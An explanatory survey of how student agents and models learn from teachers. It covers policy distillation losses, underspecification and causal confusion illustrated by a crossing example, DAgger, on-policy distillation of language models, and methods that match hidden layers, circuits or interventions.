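# Transferring semantic understanding rather than policy from teacher to student agents

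## Policies, concepts and reasons: what a teacher can pass on

In machine learning, researchers often train one model, the student, with the help of another, the teacher, that already does the job. Usually the student learns to copy the teacher's decisions, but some researchers want it to learn the teacher's concepts, its internal way of computing, or its reasons, partly because they expect such a student's decisions to be easier to understand.

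### Agents, policies and representations

An agent is a system that observes a situation, called a "state", and chooses an action. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game. The state is the picture of the track, perhaps with the car's speed and the time since the start. The actions cover direction, speed and whether to brake. The agent also receives a reward, which in the simplest version of the example is one for reaching the finish and zero otherwise. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by having it act, collect rewards and adjust itself to collect more.

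A language model can be an agent in the same sense. Its situation is the text so far and its action is the next piece of text. Over a longer task, its actions form a trajectory. *CoT-Proxy* (2026), a method for training language-model students on a teacher's behaviour, treats this trajectory as a sequence of turns.

A policy gives an agent's probability of taking each action in each situation. It describes the agent's behaviour completely but not how the agent arrives at it, so two networks that compute in quite different ways can have the same policy. Most disputes about teachers and students come from this fact.

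Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and the list a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. A representation differs from a policy, and one representation can serve several policies. In *RAIL* (2026), short for representation-aligned imitation learning, researchers trained a teacher and a student to share a representation on one task. They then froze the parts of both networks that produce it and trained a policy for a second task on top of it, using only the teacher's observations. The student ran this policy on its own observations with no further training. In two environments, its success rate matched that of a student trained directly on the second task (1.0 for both), and in the third it nearly did (0.83 against 0.84).

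Part of a representation may correspond to something people have a name for. A concept is a reusable piece of knowledge about a situation that is relevant to deciding what to do, such as "a pedestrian is near". A reason, or rationale, is a stated ground for a decision, given in words or as a logical rule, such as "brake, because a pedestrian is near". A network can represent a concept without having words for it, or produce the words without representing the concept.

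### The policy distillation loss

Policy distillation trains a student to reproduce the teacher's action probabilities. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2015) introduced the method under that name for game-playing networks. The student starts with random weights and, according to *Proximal Policy Distillation* (Spigler, 2024), usually differs from the teacher in architecture or training settings.

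*Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes its method from ordinary imitation learning because a teacher network provides more information than a recording of an expert. Engineers can run the teacher on any situation, including ones it would never have reached by itself, and read off its probability for every action. Suppose a car approaching a crossing can brake, coast or accelerate. A recording would show that the expert braked. The teacher might assign probabilities of 0.70 to braking, 0.25 to coasting and 0.05 to accelerating, so the student also learns that coasting is a passable second choice and accelerating is a bad one.

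Training then needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For each action, take the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, multiply by the teacher's probability, and add up the results:

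```
KL(teacher, student) = sum over actions a of  T(a) × ln( T(a) / S(a) )
```

If the student currently gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 to the three actions, the sum runs as follows.

| Action | Teacher T | Student S | ln(T/S) | T × ln(T/S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.336 | 0.236 |
| Coast | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.470 | −0.118 |
| Accelerate | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.693 | −0.035 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.083 |

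The total is about 0.083 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The total can't be negative, although single terms can. This value means that the student gives the actions the teacher would choose about 8% less probability, on a geometric average, than the teacher does. Putting the student's distribution first gives 0.089 for the same numbers. With the teacher first, the penalty grows without limit as the student's probability for something the teacher often does approaches zero.

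The policy distillation loss is the average of this quantity over situations:

```
Loss = average over situations s of  KL( teacher's policy in s, student's policy in s )
```

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, which reaches zero only when the two policies agree in every situation included in the average. Some papers, including Schmitt and colleagues', use cross-entropy instead of KL. In the example, the cross-entropy is 0.829, which is the 0.083 above plus 0.746 for the entropy of the teacher's distribution over the three actions. The student cannot change the 0.746, so both losses change its weights in the same way.

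The teachers that Rusu and colleagues used did not produce probabilities. They estimated the future reward for each action, and the researchers had to turn these values into probabilities. They divided each value by a number called the temperature, exponentiated it, and rescaled the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, values of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.90 become 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, which are almost equal. At 0.01, the setting Rusu and colleagues chose, they become 0.88, 0.12 and nearly zero. The "teacher's policy" that a student copies therefore depends partly on the temperature the researchers choose. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) uses the same loss, including the temperature. For a policy that outputs a single number, such as a steering angle, a squared difference can replace KL, and *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies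 Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses that simpler case.

The definition does not specify which situations to average over. Rusu and colleagues recorded the teacher playing and trained the student on the recording. Other researchers let the student act and look up what the teacher would have done in each situation the student reaches. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a teacher whose behaviour varies little visits only a small part of the situations it may have learned to handle. A student trained only on those visits cannot learn what the teacher would do in the rest. Letting the student act covers more of the situations it will meet later. With either method, though, the loss does not constrain the student's behaviour in situations left out of the average.

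### Two students at a crossing

In a hypothetical training world, pedestrians step into the road only at painted crossings, and every crossing always has a pedestrian on it. The teacher brakes for pedestrians, and two students learn from it. One student's decision to brake depends on the pedestrian, while the other's depends on the painted stripes.

At every crossing in training, both students match the teacher's probabilities of 0.70 for braking, 0.25 for coasting and 0.05 for accelerating. Suppose they also match the teacher on open road, where it gives 0.05 to braking, 0.25 to coasting and 0.70 to accelerating. The KL divergence is then zero in every situation, so both students have zero loss. Both also have perfect fidelity, which is how often a student's output agrees with the teacher's. More driving on the same streets would not reveal a difference between them, even if the students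 drove, because pedestrians in this world never appear without crossing stripes.

Then a pedestrian steps out from between two parked cars, where the road has no painted stripes. The student that learned about pedestrians brakes with probability 0.70, while the student that learned about stripes treats the road as open and accelerates with probability 0.70. The second student's KL divergence from the teacher here is about 1.72 nats, about twenty times the value in the table. But if one training situation in ten thousand had been like this, it would have added less than 0.0002 to the average loss, which an engineer could easily have mistaken for ordinary training error.

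*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The researchers tested for this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction by varying details that should not matter, such as the random seed. In every application they found models with matching scores that behaved differently on "stress tests", inputs designed to check a specific expected behaviour. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that models that satisfy the same procedure can differ in any property the procedure does not constrain.

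D'Amour and colleagues separate this from a worse case, in which the training data favour the wrong cue. One skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions doctors already judged cancerous, and a model that ignored the ink would have scored lower. In the crossing example, learning about pedestrians doesn't change the student's score, so whether training produces a student that has learned about them depends on incidental factors like the network's design and starting weights.

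The closest published case to the example is in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes two driving policies that imitate an expert. One learns from images that include the dashboard, and the other from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but the first brakes only when the brake indicator is already lit, while the second responds to the pedestrian. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that the expert brakes for a hazard on the road and braking lights the indicator, so the light and the braking occur together in the data even though the light doesn't cause the braking.

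De Haan and colleagues also measured the effect that the pair of cars illustrates. When they printed the previous action on the screen in the Atari game Pong, the imitating policy predicted the expert's held-out moves better than a policy without the hint, but scored worse when it played. They also cite earlier driving results from a near-photorealistic video game, where a policy given the car's own past positions had a better (lower) validation perplexity than one without them (0.834 against 0.989) but about twice the collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

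The brake-light mistake shows up as soon as the policy drives, because the light then comes on only if the policy itself has braked. We can then correct it by looking up the expert's answer in the situations the policy reaches. The mistake about stripes at the crossing stays hidden until the world changes, so this remedy may not correct it before then.

Engineers have also hand-coded a dependence on crosswalks into a car's software. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's software assigned most recognised objects a typical goal, such as continuing along a lane, but assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from someone's speed, provided it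 kept classifying them as a pedestrian. This rule may not have caused the crash, since the software classified the woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn. The case did not involve a teacher or student agent, but it shows that road software has to handle pedestrians away from crosswalks.

### Three meanings of "understanding"

The claim that one student understood the lesson and the other did not could be about their concepts, their reasons or their behaviour in new cases. Each of these requires a different test.

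A teacher has passed on a concept, such as "a pedestrian is near", if some value inside the student's network represents it, as in the teacher's, and the student's decision depends on that value. This can be tested with an intervention, which means changing one internal value, concept or reason and checking whether the decision changes. Finding the value is not enough, because a network can carry information that its decisions never use.

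A student that has learned the teacher's reasons should be able to give the reasons the teacher would give. Researchers can test this by asking for the student's reasons and comparing them with the teacher's. A match doesn't show that the student's explanation is faithful, meaning that the stated reason caused the decision. Testing faithfulness also requires an intervention.

The claim about behaviour is that the student extends what it learned to new cases in line with the teacher's reasons. This can be tested without looking inside the network. D'Amour and colleagues describe a suitable stress test, called a contrastive evaluation, which changes one thing in an input and compares the outputs. For example, if a scene contains a pedestrian and crossing stripes, the student should still brake when only the stripes are erased, but drive on when only the pedestrian is removed.

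A student can give the teacher's reasons, have its concepts or behave well in new cases without doing all three. A student that relies on stripes can be trained to print "a pedestrian is near" whenever it brakes. It then gives the teacher's reason correctly on every training scene, but still accelerates at the person between the parked cars. A student that brakes only when a pedestrian and a crossing are both present does have the concept of a pedestrian, and an intervention would confirm this, because switching off the value for "pedestrian" stops the braking. It still fails in the new case, where there is no crossing. A student that brakes for anything moving into its lane stops for the pedestrian, though it has no concept of a pedestrian and no reason to give. Its behaviour would differ from the teacher's only in cases like a plastic bag drifting into the lane. A judgement that a student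 behaves well in new cases is therefore always relative to the cases someone thought to try.

All of these tests also use the teacher as the standard. The teacher in the example brakes for pedestrians by stipulation, but a real teacher trained on the same streets might have learned to brake for stripes, since underspecification affects teachers as much as students. A student could then adopt the teacher's concept, its reason and its way of extending both, and still fail to brake for the pedestrian.

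Researchers sometimes speak of passing on meaning in none of these senses. *ESI* (2026) uses the term "semantic-level transfer" in describing a system where a large language model guides a policy that controls physical actions. The language model interprets the scene, picks the next operation and gives it to the policy as an explicit local goal, while continuing to organise the larger task itself. The term leaves open whether the policy gains a concept or only learns to carry out instructions, though an intervention might show which.

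### Four views of what to pass on

Researchers disagree about what a student should receive, and their methods reflect four views. The first is that the teacher's decisions are enough, provided the student copies them over a wide enough range of situations. The second is that the student should match the teacher's internal computation as well as its outputs, by copying either its representations or the small sets of parts that carry out particular steps. The third is that the teacher should pass on concepts and the student should use them to make its decisions. The fourth is that the teacher should give its reasons along with its decisions, as in *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where the teacher attaches an explanation to the action it advises.

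## The view that copying the teacher's decisions is enough

The case for copying decisions starts from the idea that a network's knowledge is its learned mapping from inputs to outputs, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) propose in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argue against equating knowledge with the values of the weights, because that makes it hard to see how the same knowledge could move into a network of a different shape. For an agent, the mapping is the policy. On this view, a student that matched the teacher's probabilities in every situation would have all of the teacher's knowledge, and no test of behaviour could tell the two apart.

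On this view, the student that brakes for painted stripes learned only part of the teacher's policy, because its training left out situations in which stripes or pedestrians appear without the other. The remedy is to copy the teacher in more situations. Copying also lets engineers choose the student's form, such as a decision tree or a short program.

### What the probabilities add to the chosen action

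Hinton and colleagues describe a classifier that is shown a picture of a BMW. It assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but one many times larger than it assigns to "carrot". Unlike the label "BMW", the ratio of these probabilities contains information about which things the network treats as alike, and so about how it will generalise.

These probabilities are often too small to affect training. A network might give one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. To bring out the difference, Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature T, the same divisor that Rusu and colleagues later set low. For raw outputs z, the probabilities q are:

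```
q_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over j of exp(z_j / T)
```

At a temperature of 20, the first image gets probabilities of about 0.54 for 2, 0.27 for 3 and 0.19 for 7, ignoring the other seven digits. The student trains at the same temperature and goes back to a temperature of 1 afterwards.

The researchers tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong, mostly because a constant that it added to its output for "3" was far too low. Once they raised this constant, it got 98.6% of the 3s right. They chose the new value using test performance, which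 makes the result look slightly better than it should. But adjusting one constant can't teach a network what a 3 looks like, so the student must have learned that from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

Rusu and colleagues applied the idea to Atari games in 2015. They compared students that learned only the teacher's best action with students that learned its probabilities. On Breakout, learning the best action gave 77.6% of the teacher's score and learning the probabilities gave 94.7%. On three other games, learning the probabilities was ahead by 2 to 7 percentage points. Across ten games, students with 25%, 7% and 4% of the teacher's parameters averaged 108.3%, 101.7% and 83.9% of its score. Scores varied widely between games, and on Space Invaders the same three students scored 78.6%, 49.4% and 20.9%. A single larger network that learned all ten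 games from ten teachers averaged 89.3%. The tests began from positions that human experts had reached, so a student could not score well by replaying memorised sequences.

### Why a copying student drifts, and how to stop it

Rusu and colleagues made 5% of their teachers' actions random while recording them, which widened the range of situations in the data. Recording only the teacher still has a known weakness, which is that one error by the student can lead to more. Suppose a student driver makes the wrong choice once in a thousand decisions, measured on the situations the teacher visits. At that rate, a trip of 100 decisions would contain 0.1 errors on average. But one error can put the car slightly too close to the kerb, where the teacher never drove, so the training data contain no example of steering back. The student is then more likely to make a second error, which takes it further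 from anything it has seen. If it gets every decision after the first error wrong, the average rises to about 4.9 errors per trip.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general result. A student with error rate ε on the teacher's situations can make up to T²ε errors over T steps, and in some problems the number really does grow with the square of T. Their repair is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

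1. The teacher acts, and the researchers record each situation with the teacher's action.
2. They train a student on the record.
3. The student acts, and they record what the teacher would have done in each situation the student reaches.
4. They add these cases to the record, train a new student on all of it, and go back to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, they keep the student that does best in validation.

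The record now includes the car near the kerb, along with the teacher's answer. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds and data, the student's extra loss grows roughly as u × T × ε. The term ε is the error rate of the best available student on the accumulated situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to T, the length of the trip. If it cannot recover, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. The method also assumes that the teacher answers well in situations it would never reach by itself, which is reasonable for a human driver but less so for a network trained only on its own driving.

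Spigler compared the two ways of collecting situations on Atari, on simulated bodies in MuJoCo, and on Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels for testing. He also tried a third method, in which the student acts and learns from its own rewards as well as from the teacher. Students about a quarter of the teacher's size achieved the following fractions of the teacher's score.

| Games | Teacher acts | Student acts | Student acts and learns from reward |
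|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| MuJoCo | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Procgen | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Letting the student act helped on Atari and Procgen, though the confidence intervals of the first two columns overlap slightly. On Procgen, adding the reward helped more.

Combining reward with copying goes back at least to kickstarting, the method of Schmitt and colleagues. The student acts, and its loss has two parts:

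```
Loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × cross-entropy(teacher, student)
```

The weight λ starts high and then falls, so the student learns mostly from the teacher at first. The researchers set λ by training several students in parallel and letting weaker ones adopt the settings of stronger ones. On a suite of thirty 3D tasks, a large student with a small teacher needed about 1 billion frames to reach the score the teacher had reached after 10 billion. By 2 billion frames λ was close to zero, and the student went on to score 56.9 against the teacher's 39.7. With a specialist teacher for each task, a student needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and its final score was 42% higher.

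Reward can also make up for faults in the teacher. Spigler added noise to the weights of some Atari teachers, which cut their scores to 0.34 of the original. Students that only copied these teachers reached 0.40 or 0.46, while students that also learned from reward reached 0.64. These results support using the teacher's decisions but weaken the claim that the decisions are enough.

### On-policy distillation of language models

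Language models have the same drift problem, because each word a model writes becomes part of its next situation. On-policy distillation deals with it much as DAgger does. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and gives, at every position, its own probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then reduces the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

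```
Loss = average over positions h in the student's answers of
       KL( student's probabilities at h, teacher's probabilities at h )
```

The student's distribution comes first here, so the penalty falls mainly on tokens that the student tends to write and the teacher does not. Other versions put the teacher's distribution first, and *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two perform about equally well. The teacher does not check whether the final answer is right in either version. Reinforcement learning uses the final answer, but it usually gives one reward for a whole response, while distillation gives a signal at every token.

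On-policy distillation can produce large gains. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Its success rate on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, was 14.7% before training. Fine-tuning on fixed examples raised this to 23.3%, reinforcement learning to 22.3%, and on-policy distillation to 32.6%.

But the improvement may not last. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, found that students improved quickly and then levelled off or got worse, especially when teacher and student came from different model families. Having the student write eight answers per question instead of one made little difference, so the researchers attribute the problem to the copying objective rather than sampling noise.

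*Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of ordinary on-policy distillation. If the teacher would have changed course at the fiftieth word, its advice on the fifty-first still concerns a text in which the student carried on, so the student never sees what should follow the correction. In the paper's method, OLIVE, the student writes the opening and learns from the teacher's continuation of it. The tests used a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the student's success rate was 19.4% before training, 22.3% after ordinary on-policy distillation and 40.0% after OLIVE, against the teacher's 52.1%. On the harder ScienceWorld, the student's success rate was zero after ordinary distillation and 7.5% after OLIVE, about half the teacher's rate.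 The work is still in progress, but it favours the view that copying is enough, since OLIVE also teaches only decisions, though it changes which ones the student sees.

### Weighting the teacher's advice by its effect on reward

Sabbaghi and colleagues make the more basic objection that a choice may be right for a teacher able to carry it through but wrong for a student that can't.

Suppose a student can solve a maths problem by a long method, with which it succeeds 60% of the time, or by a shortcut, with which it succeeds 20% of the time. It takes the shortcut one time in ten, so it solves 56% of problems. The teacher also succeeds 60% of the time with the long method, but it succeeds 95% of the time with the shortcut and takes it nine times in ten, so it solves 91.5%. If all the student's probabilities move a tenth of the way towards the teacher's, the student takes the shortcut 18% of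 the time, succeeds with it 27.5% of the time, and solves only 54% of problems. It gets back to its starting level about two-fifths of the way to the teacher. A student that is too small to get that far ends up solving fewer problems than it did before training.

Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that adding a reward term to the copying loss does not always prevent them. To look for the effect in practice, they took 512 answers by the small Qwen model, inserted the teacher's top token at the position where student and teacher disagreed most, and let the student finish. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. The experiment shows that the teacher's advice is unreliable one token at a time, but it didn't test a student that had also learned the teacher's next steps.

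Their remedy is to weight each teacher action by its advantage, which measures how much the action changes the student's own chance of success:

```
A(h, a) = student's expected reward after taking action a at h
          − student's expected reward at h

Objective = average over h of  sum over a of  T(a) × A(h, a) × ln S(a)
```

Training maximizes this objective. In the example, the shortcut's advantage is 0.20 − 0.56 = −0.36, so for now the student becomes less likely to take it. The advantage becomes positive if the student gets good enough at finishing the shortcut, but a student that rarely takes it will get little practice.

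The researchers estimate advantages from answers the student has already written, because measuring them directly would mean trying every alternative token and letting the student finish each time. They take each answer's reward, subtract the average reward of the other answers to the same question, and scale the update for each token by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, capped at 4. A second term adjusts the tokens that the teacher might have chosen instead.

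This raised the student's AIME score from 32.6% to 35.0%, a gain of less than one problem on average, since the competition has only thirty. The improvement was clearer on held-out problems from the training collection, where the score rose from 73.2% with the better of the two copying methods to 78.4%. There was no improvement on another competition set. The method made a bigger difference when the teacher was a copy of the student that could see the solution. With that teacher, the small model scored 15.6% on AIME after ordinary distillation and 35.0% after the weighted version. On one set of fifty biology questions, however, the weighted version lowered a different model's score from 36% to 32%, while ordinary distillation raised it to 44%.

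Wang, Li and colleagues use the teacher more sparingly. Their method starts from ordinary reinforcement learning and uses the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's to decide which tokens in a good answer get most of the credit. Answers with below-average reward get the usual penalty, without input from the teacher. They report better results than either reinforcement learning or distillation alone, with substantial gains across model families. Both remedies still use the teacher's probabilities to guide training, but neither aims to make the student match them.

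### Properties that nobody set out to teach

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from image classifiers. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a teacher on pictures with randomly altered colours, so that it learned to ignore such changes. The student saw only unaltered pictures and learned from their labels and the teacher's probabilities. The teacher gave the same answer to a picture and a recoloured version of it 92.5% of the time. A student trained without the teacher did so 71.3% of the time, and the distilled student 82.1%, closing about half the gap. The gain was much smaller when the teacher had no colour training, so most of it depended on that training.

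Students also inherited some of the teacher's weaknesses. Images designed to fool the teacher fooled a student trained alone 44.2% of the time, and fooled students that had learned from that teacher 48% to 52% of the time. In a similar experiment, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled both kinds of student about equally. Ojha and colleagues suggest that the teacher's outputs indicate how far each image lies from the boundaries between the teacher's categories. A student that matches enough of these distances ends up with similar boundaries, and so behaves similarly on images it has never seen.

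This supports the claim that a policy contains more than a list of answers. But the student gets whatever comes with the policy, and the researchers found that an otherwise fair student can pick up bias from an unfair teacher. The transfer also depends on how similar the two networks are. When the teacher was a transformer and the student was a convolutional network, an older design for images, the colour effect was weaker and the student no longer shared the teacher's weakness to altered images.

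### Students that do not match their teachers

The argument for copying assumes that the student learns to match the teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested this by giving both the same architecture, so that the student could match the teacher exactly by learning the same weights. Student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test cases when a small network was trained on handwritten digits with plenty of extra images. Agreement was far lower for a larger network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred categories, even after the researchers added artificial images to the training set.

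The student's size could not be the cause of the mismatch. The researchers found similar results with another type of network, with a larger image collection and with film reviews. They attributed much of the mismatch to optimisation, because the student did not match the teacher even on the examples it had trained on. Showing the student more situations, the usual remedy when copying fails, can't fully solve that problem.

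The mismatch sometimes helped the student. When trained on only the original images, the CIFAR-100 student was more accurate than its teacher, and its accuracy fell as extra images made it agree more with the teacher. When the teacher was a group of three networks, and so more accurate than the student, agreement and accuracy rose together. A student that beats its teacher can't be an exact copy, and that includes the Atari students that scored 108%. Their scores show that distillation is a good way to train a small network, but not that the students copied the teacher's policy exactly.

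Even high agreement doesn't by itself show that a student learned from its teacher. Stanton and colleagues point out that a network with 75% accuracy must agree with one of 95% accuracy on at least 70% of cases, even if neither learned from the other. They therefore suggest comparing the student with a second student that learned from a different teacher. Their experiments used only classifiers, so they don't show how far an agent's policy would depart from its teacher's.

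*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) is about a loss that occurs earlier, when researchers collect the teacher's answers. A language model can give many answers to a question, but standard practice is to sample one and train the student on it. Over enough questions the samples would reflect the teacher's probabilities, but with a limited set the student can just fit the answers it gets. Cui and Pei find that a student trained this way gives less varied answers, while students trained separately still differ a good deal from one another. Training on single samples discards the probabilities on which Hinton and colleagues built their case. One remedy Cui and Pei propose is to average several teacher responses per question, which reduces the noise in proportion to the number of responses but requires running the teacher that many times.

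## The view that the student should copy the teacher's internal computation

A student can match the teacher's outputs while computing them differently, so some researchers want training to shape the student's internal computation too. They have tried copying the teacher's hidden layers, the effects of changing values inside the teacher, and selected circuits, which are small sets of a network's parts that carry out an identifiable computation.

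In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) examined how ordinary distillation affects circuits. They compared GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with DistilGPT2, a public model trained to copy GPT-2's outputs.

### How distillation changed GPT-2's circuits

Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block called an MLP, which processes each position separately. GPT-2 has 12 layers and DistilGPT2 has 6, with 12 heads in each layer. The task was to continue a number sequence scattered through filler text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Haskins and Adams scored each model by its logit difference, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability it assigned to the correct next number and the probability it assigned to the last number already given. GPT-2 scored 6.12, a ratio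 of about 450, and DistilGPT2 scored 3.75, a ratio of about 43.

To locate each circuit, the researchers ablated one head or MLP at a time, replacing its activity with an average taken from scrambled sequences. They kept every part whose ablation reduced the logit difference by at least 20%, then cut individual connections between parts to find the ones that mattered. The circuits kept about four-fifths of each model's logit difference when everything else was ablated. Both models slightly preferred the wrong number when only the circuit was ablated.

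The two circuits had several heads with the same role, but the student depended on them much more.

| Role of the head | Change in teacher's logit difference when ablated | Change in student's |
|---|---|---|
| Finds repeated elements | −28% | no such head found |
| Detects the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves them to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
| Picks out the last number so that the model can produce the next | −35% | −78% |

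Without its number detector, the teacher would still rate the correct answer about 60 times as likely as the wrong one, while the student would rate it only 1.6 times as likely.

The student had also merged some parts. One of its MLPs resembled two of the teacher's and seemed to perform their shared function of computing the next number. Another of the teacher's MLPs, which pushed the model towards repeating the last number, had no counterpart in the student. Its absence was an improvement, so copying the teacher's computation exactly would have preserved a fault.

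Some of the student's greater dependence on individual components follows from its size. It has half as many heads, so even if both models spread the work evenly, removing one would hurt the student about twice as much. But averaged over components, ablation hurt DistilGPT2 four times as much as GPT-2. The student-to-teacher ratio was about 2.7 for a pair from the BERT family and about 2.6 for a pair from the Llama family. Haskins and Adams expect such students to be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but they measured the effect of removing components, which is a different kind of disturbance.

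### Matching hidden layers

The oldest remedy is to train the student's hidden layers to resemble the teacher's. Romero and colleagues introduced it in 2014 with FitNets, image classifiers that were thinner and deeper than their teachers. They first trained the student's layers, up to a middle one, to predict the values in a middle layer of the teacher, using a small extra network to convert between the two layers' sizes. Then they trained the whole student to copy the teacher's outputs.

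Later methods mostly combine the two steps in one loss, which Görgün, Gürbüz and Alatan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation Layer that Lets the Student Decide*, write in this general form:

```
Loss = label loss + λ × distance( g_s(student's layer), g_t(teacher's layer) )
```

The functions g_s and g_t convert the two layers to a common size, and λ sets how much the match counts.

Training the student to match the teacher's hidden layer can penalize a shortcut that matching outputs misses. In the crossing example, suppose the teacher's hidden layer encodes where the pedestrian is standing as well as whether there is one. A student that looks only at the painted stripes would have zero loss on the outputs but not on the hidden layer, because the stripes look the same wherever the pedestrian stands. If the layer encoded only whether a pedestrian was present, the stripes would predict it perfectly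 and the extra loss wouldn't help. A student could also reproduce the pedestrian's position in its hidden layer and still brake for the stripes.

Görgün and colleagues also object that a middle layer is useful to the teacher partly because of the layers above it, so a student with fewer layers left may be unable to use the same values. They cite studies in which matching worked better just before the output than in the middle of the network, and in their own tests one form of middle-layer matching made the student worse. They instead add a layer to the student that compares each region of an image with patterns that are useful to the teacher, such as a wing or a tyre. The student learns for itself how to use each match and can ignore those that don't help.

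For reinforcement-learning agents, hidden layers have the practical advantage that they don't require the two agents to share a set of actions. KL divergence compares probabilities over the same actions, so it is undefined between a four-legged robot and a six-legged one with more joints. Wan, Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *Mutual Information Based Knowledge Transfer Under State-Action Dimension Mismatch*, get round this by mixing the teacher's hidden values into the student's. An encoder, trained along with the student, first converts the student's observation into a list of the length the teacher expects. Then, at each layer:

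```
student's new value = activation( p × student's own value + (1 − p) × teacher's value )
```

The weight p is learned, and a penalty pushes it towards 1 during training. By the end, the student runs without the teacher and, according to Wan and colleagues, performs as well as it would with continued help. In simulated walking tasks with many-legged bodies, students learned from less experience than agents trained from scratch. But these results show only that the teacher's values were useful during training. Once p reaches 1, the loss does not require the student's computation to resemble the teacher's.

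### Taking visual features from a larger model

The teacher need not be an agent trained on the same task. In *VLMs-Guided Representation Distillation for Efficient Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, to teach a small driving agent in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their method, DGC, uses information about the scene from the larger model to train the agent's visual encoder, which turns a camera image into a short list of numbers. The agent still learns to drive from reward.

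The large model receives three recent camera images and the car's latest steering and throttle values. It is instructed to describe the surroundings, anticipate what could happen, set priorities and name the kinds of object that matter most. DGC converts the answers into a training signal for the encoder, so the signal is based on what the model describes as important rather than on a copy of its middle layers.

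The supplement to *VLMs-Guided Representation Distillation* explains why the researchers didn't copy the large model's driving. Its steering and throttle values usually reflected a sensible general action, such as braking lightly, but were too coarse for fine control. Its descriptions were better, though they contained some mistakes. One included a car in the right-hand lane but didn't list it as a possible collision risk. Speed was another reason to keep the large model out of the car. One model the researchers measured has 8.3 billion parameters and took about nine seconds per answer, while the finished agent has 6 million parameters and takes 1.5 milliseconds.

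Xu and colleagues report that the agent learned from less driving experience and set a new best result on the benchmark. *Semore* (2025) develops the idea by giving the agent one encoder for what is in the scene and another for how it is moving, and training the first to produce features like those of a vision-language model. By contrast, Lee, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Large Vision Language Model Distillation*, train the agent on the actions a large vision-language model suggests.

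### Matching the effects of interventions

To make the student use the values it holds, *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) builds interventions into the training. The researchers first choose which neurons in the student should correspond to which in the teacher. Training then includes the following steps:

1. Run the teacher on one input, the source, and save the values of the chosen neurons.
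2. Run it on a second input, the base, but overwrite those neurons with the saved values, and record the output.
3. Do the same in the student with the corresponding neurons.
4. Adjust the student to bring its output closer to the teacher's.

Suppose the source is a crossing with a pedestrian, the base is an open road, and the chosen neurons in the teacher represent the pedestrian. After the swap, the teacher brakes on an empty road. A student that stored the pedestrian's position in the corresponding neurons but ignored it would keep driving, and the loss would penalise the student for this. The full objective adds this term to three familiar ones, which train the student to predict missing words, copy the teacher's outputs and match its hidden layers.

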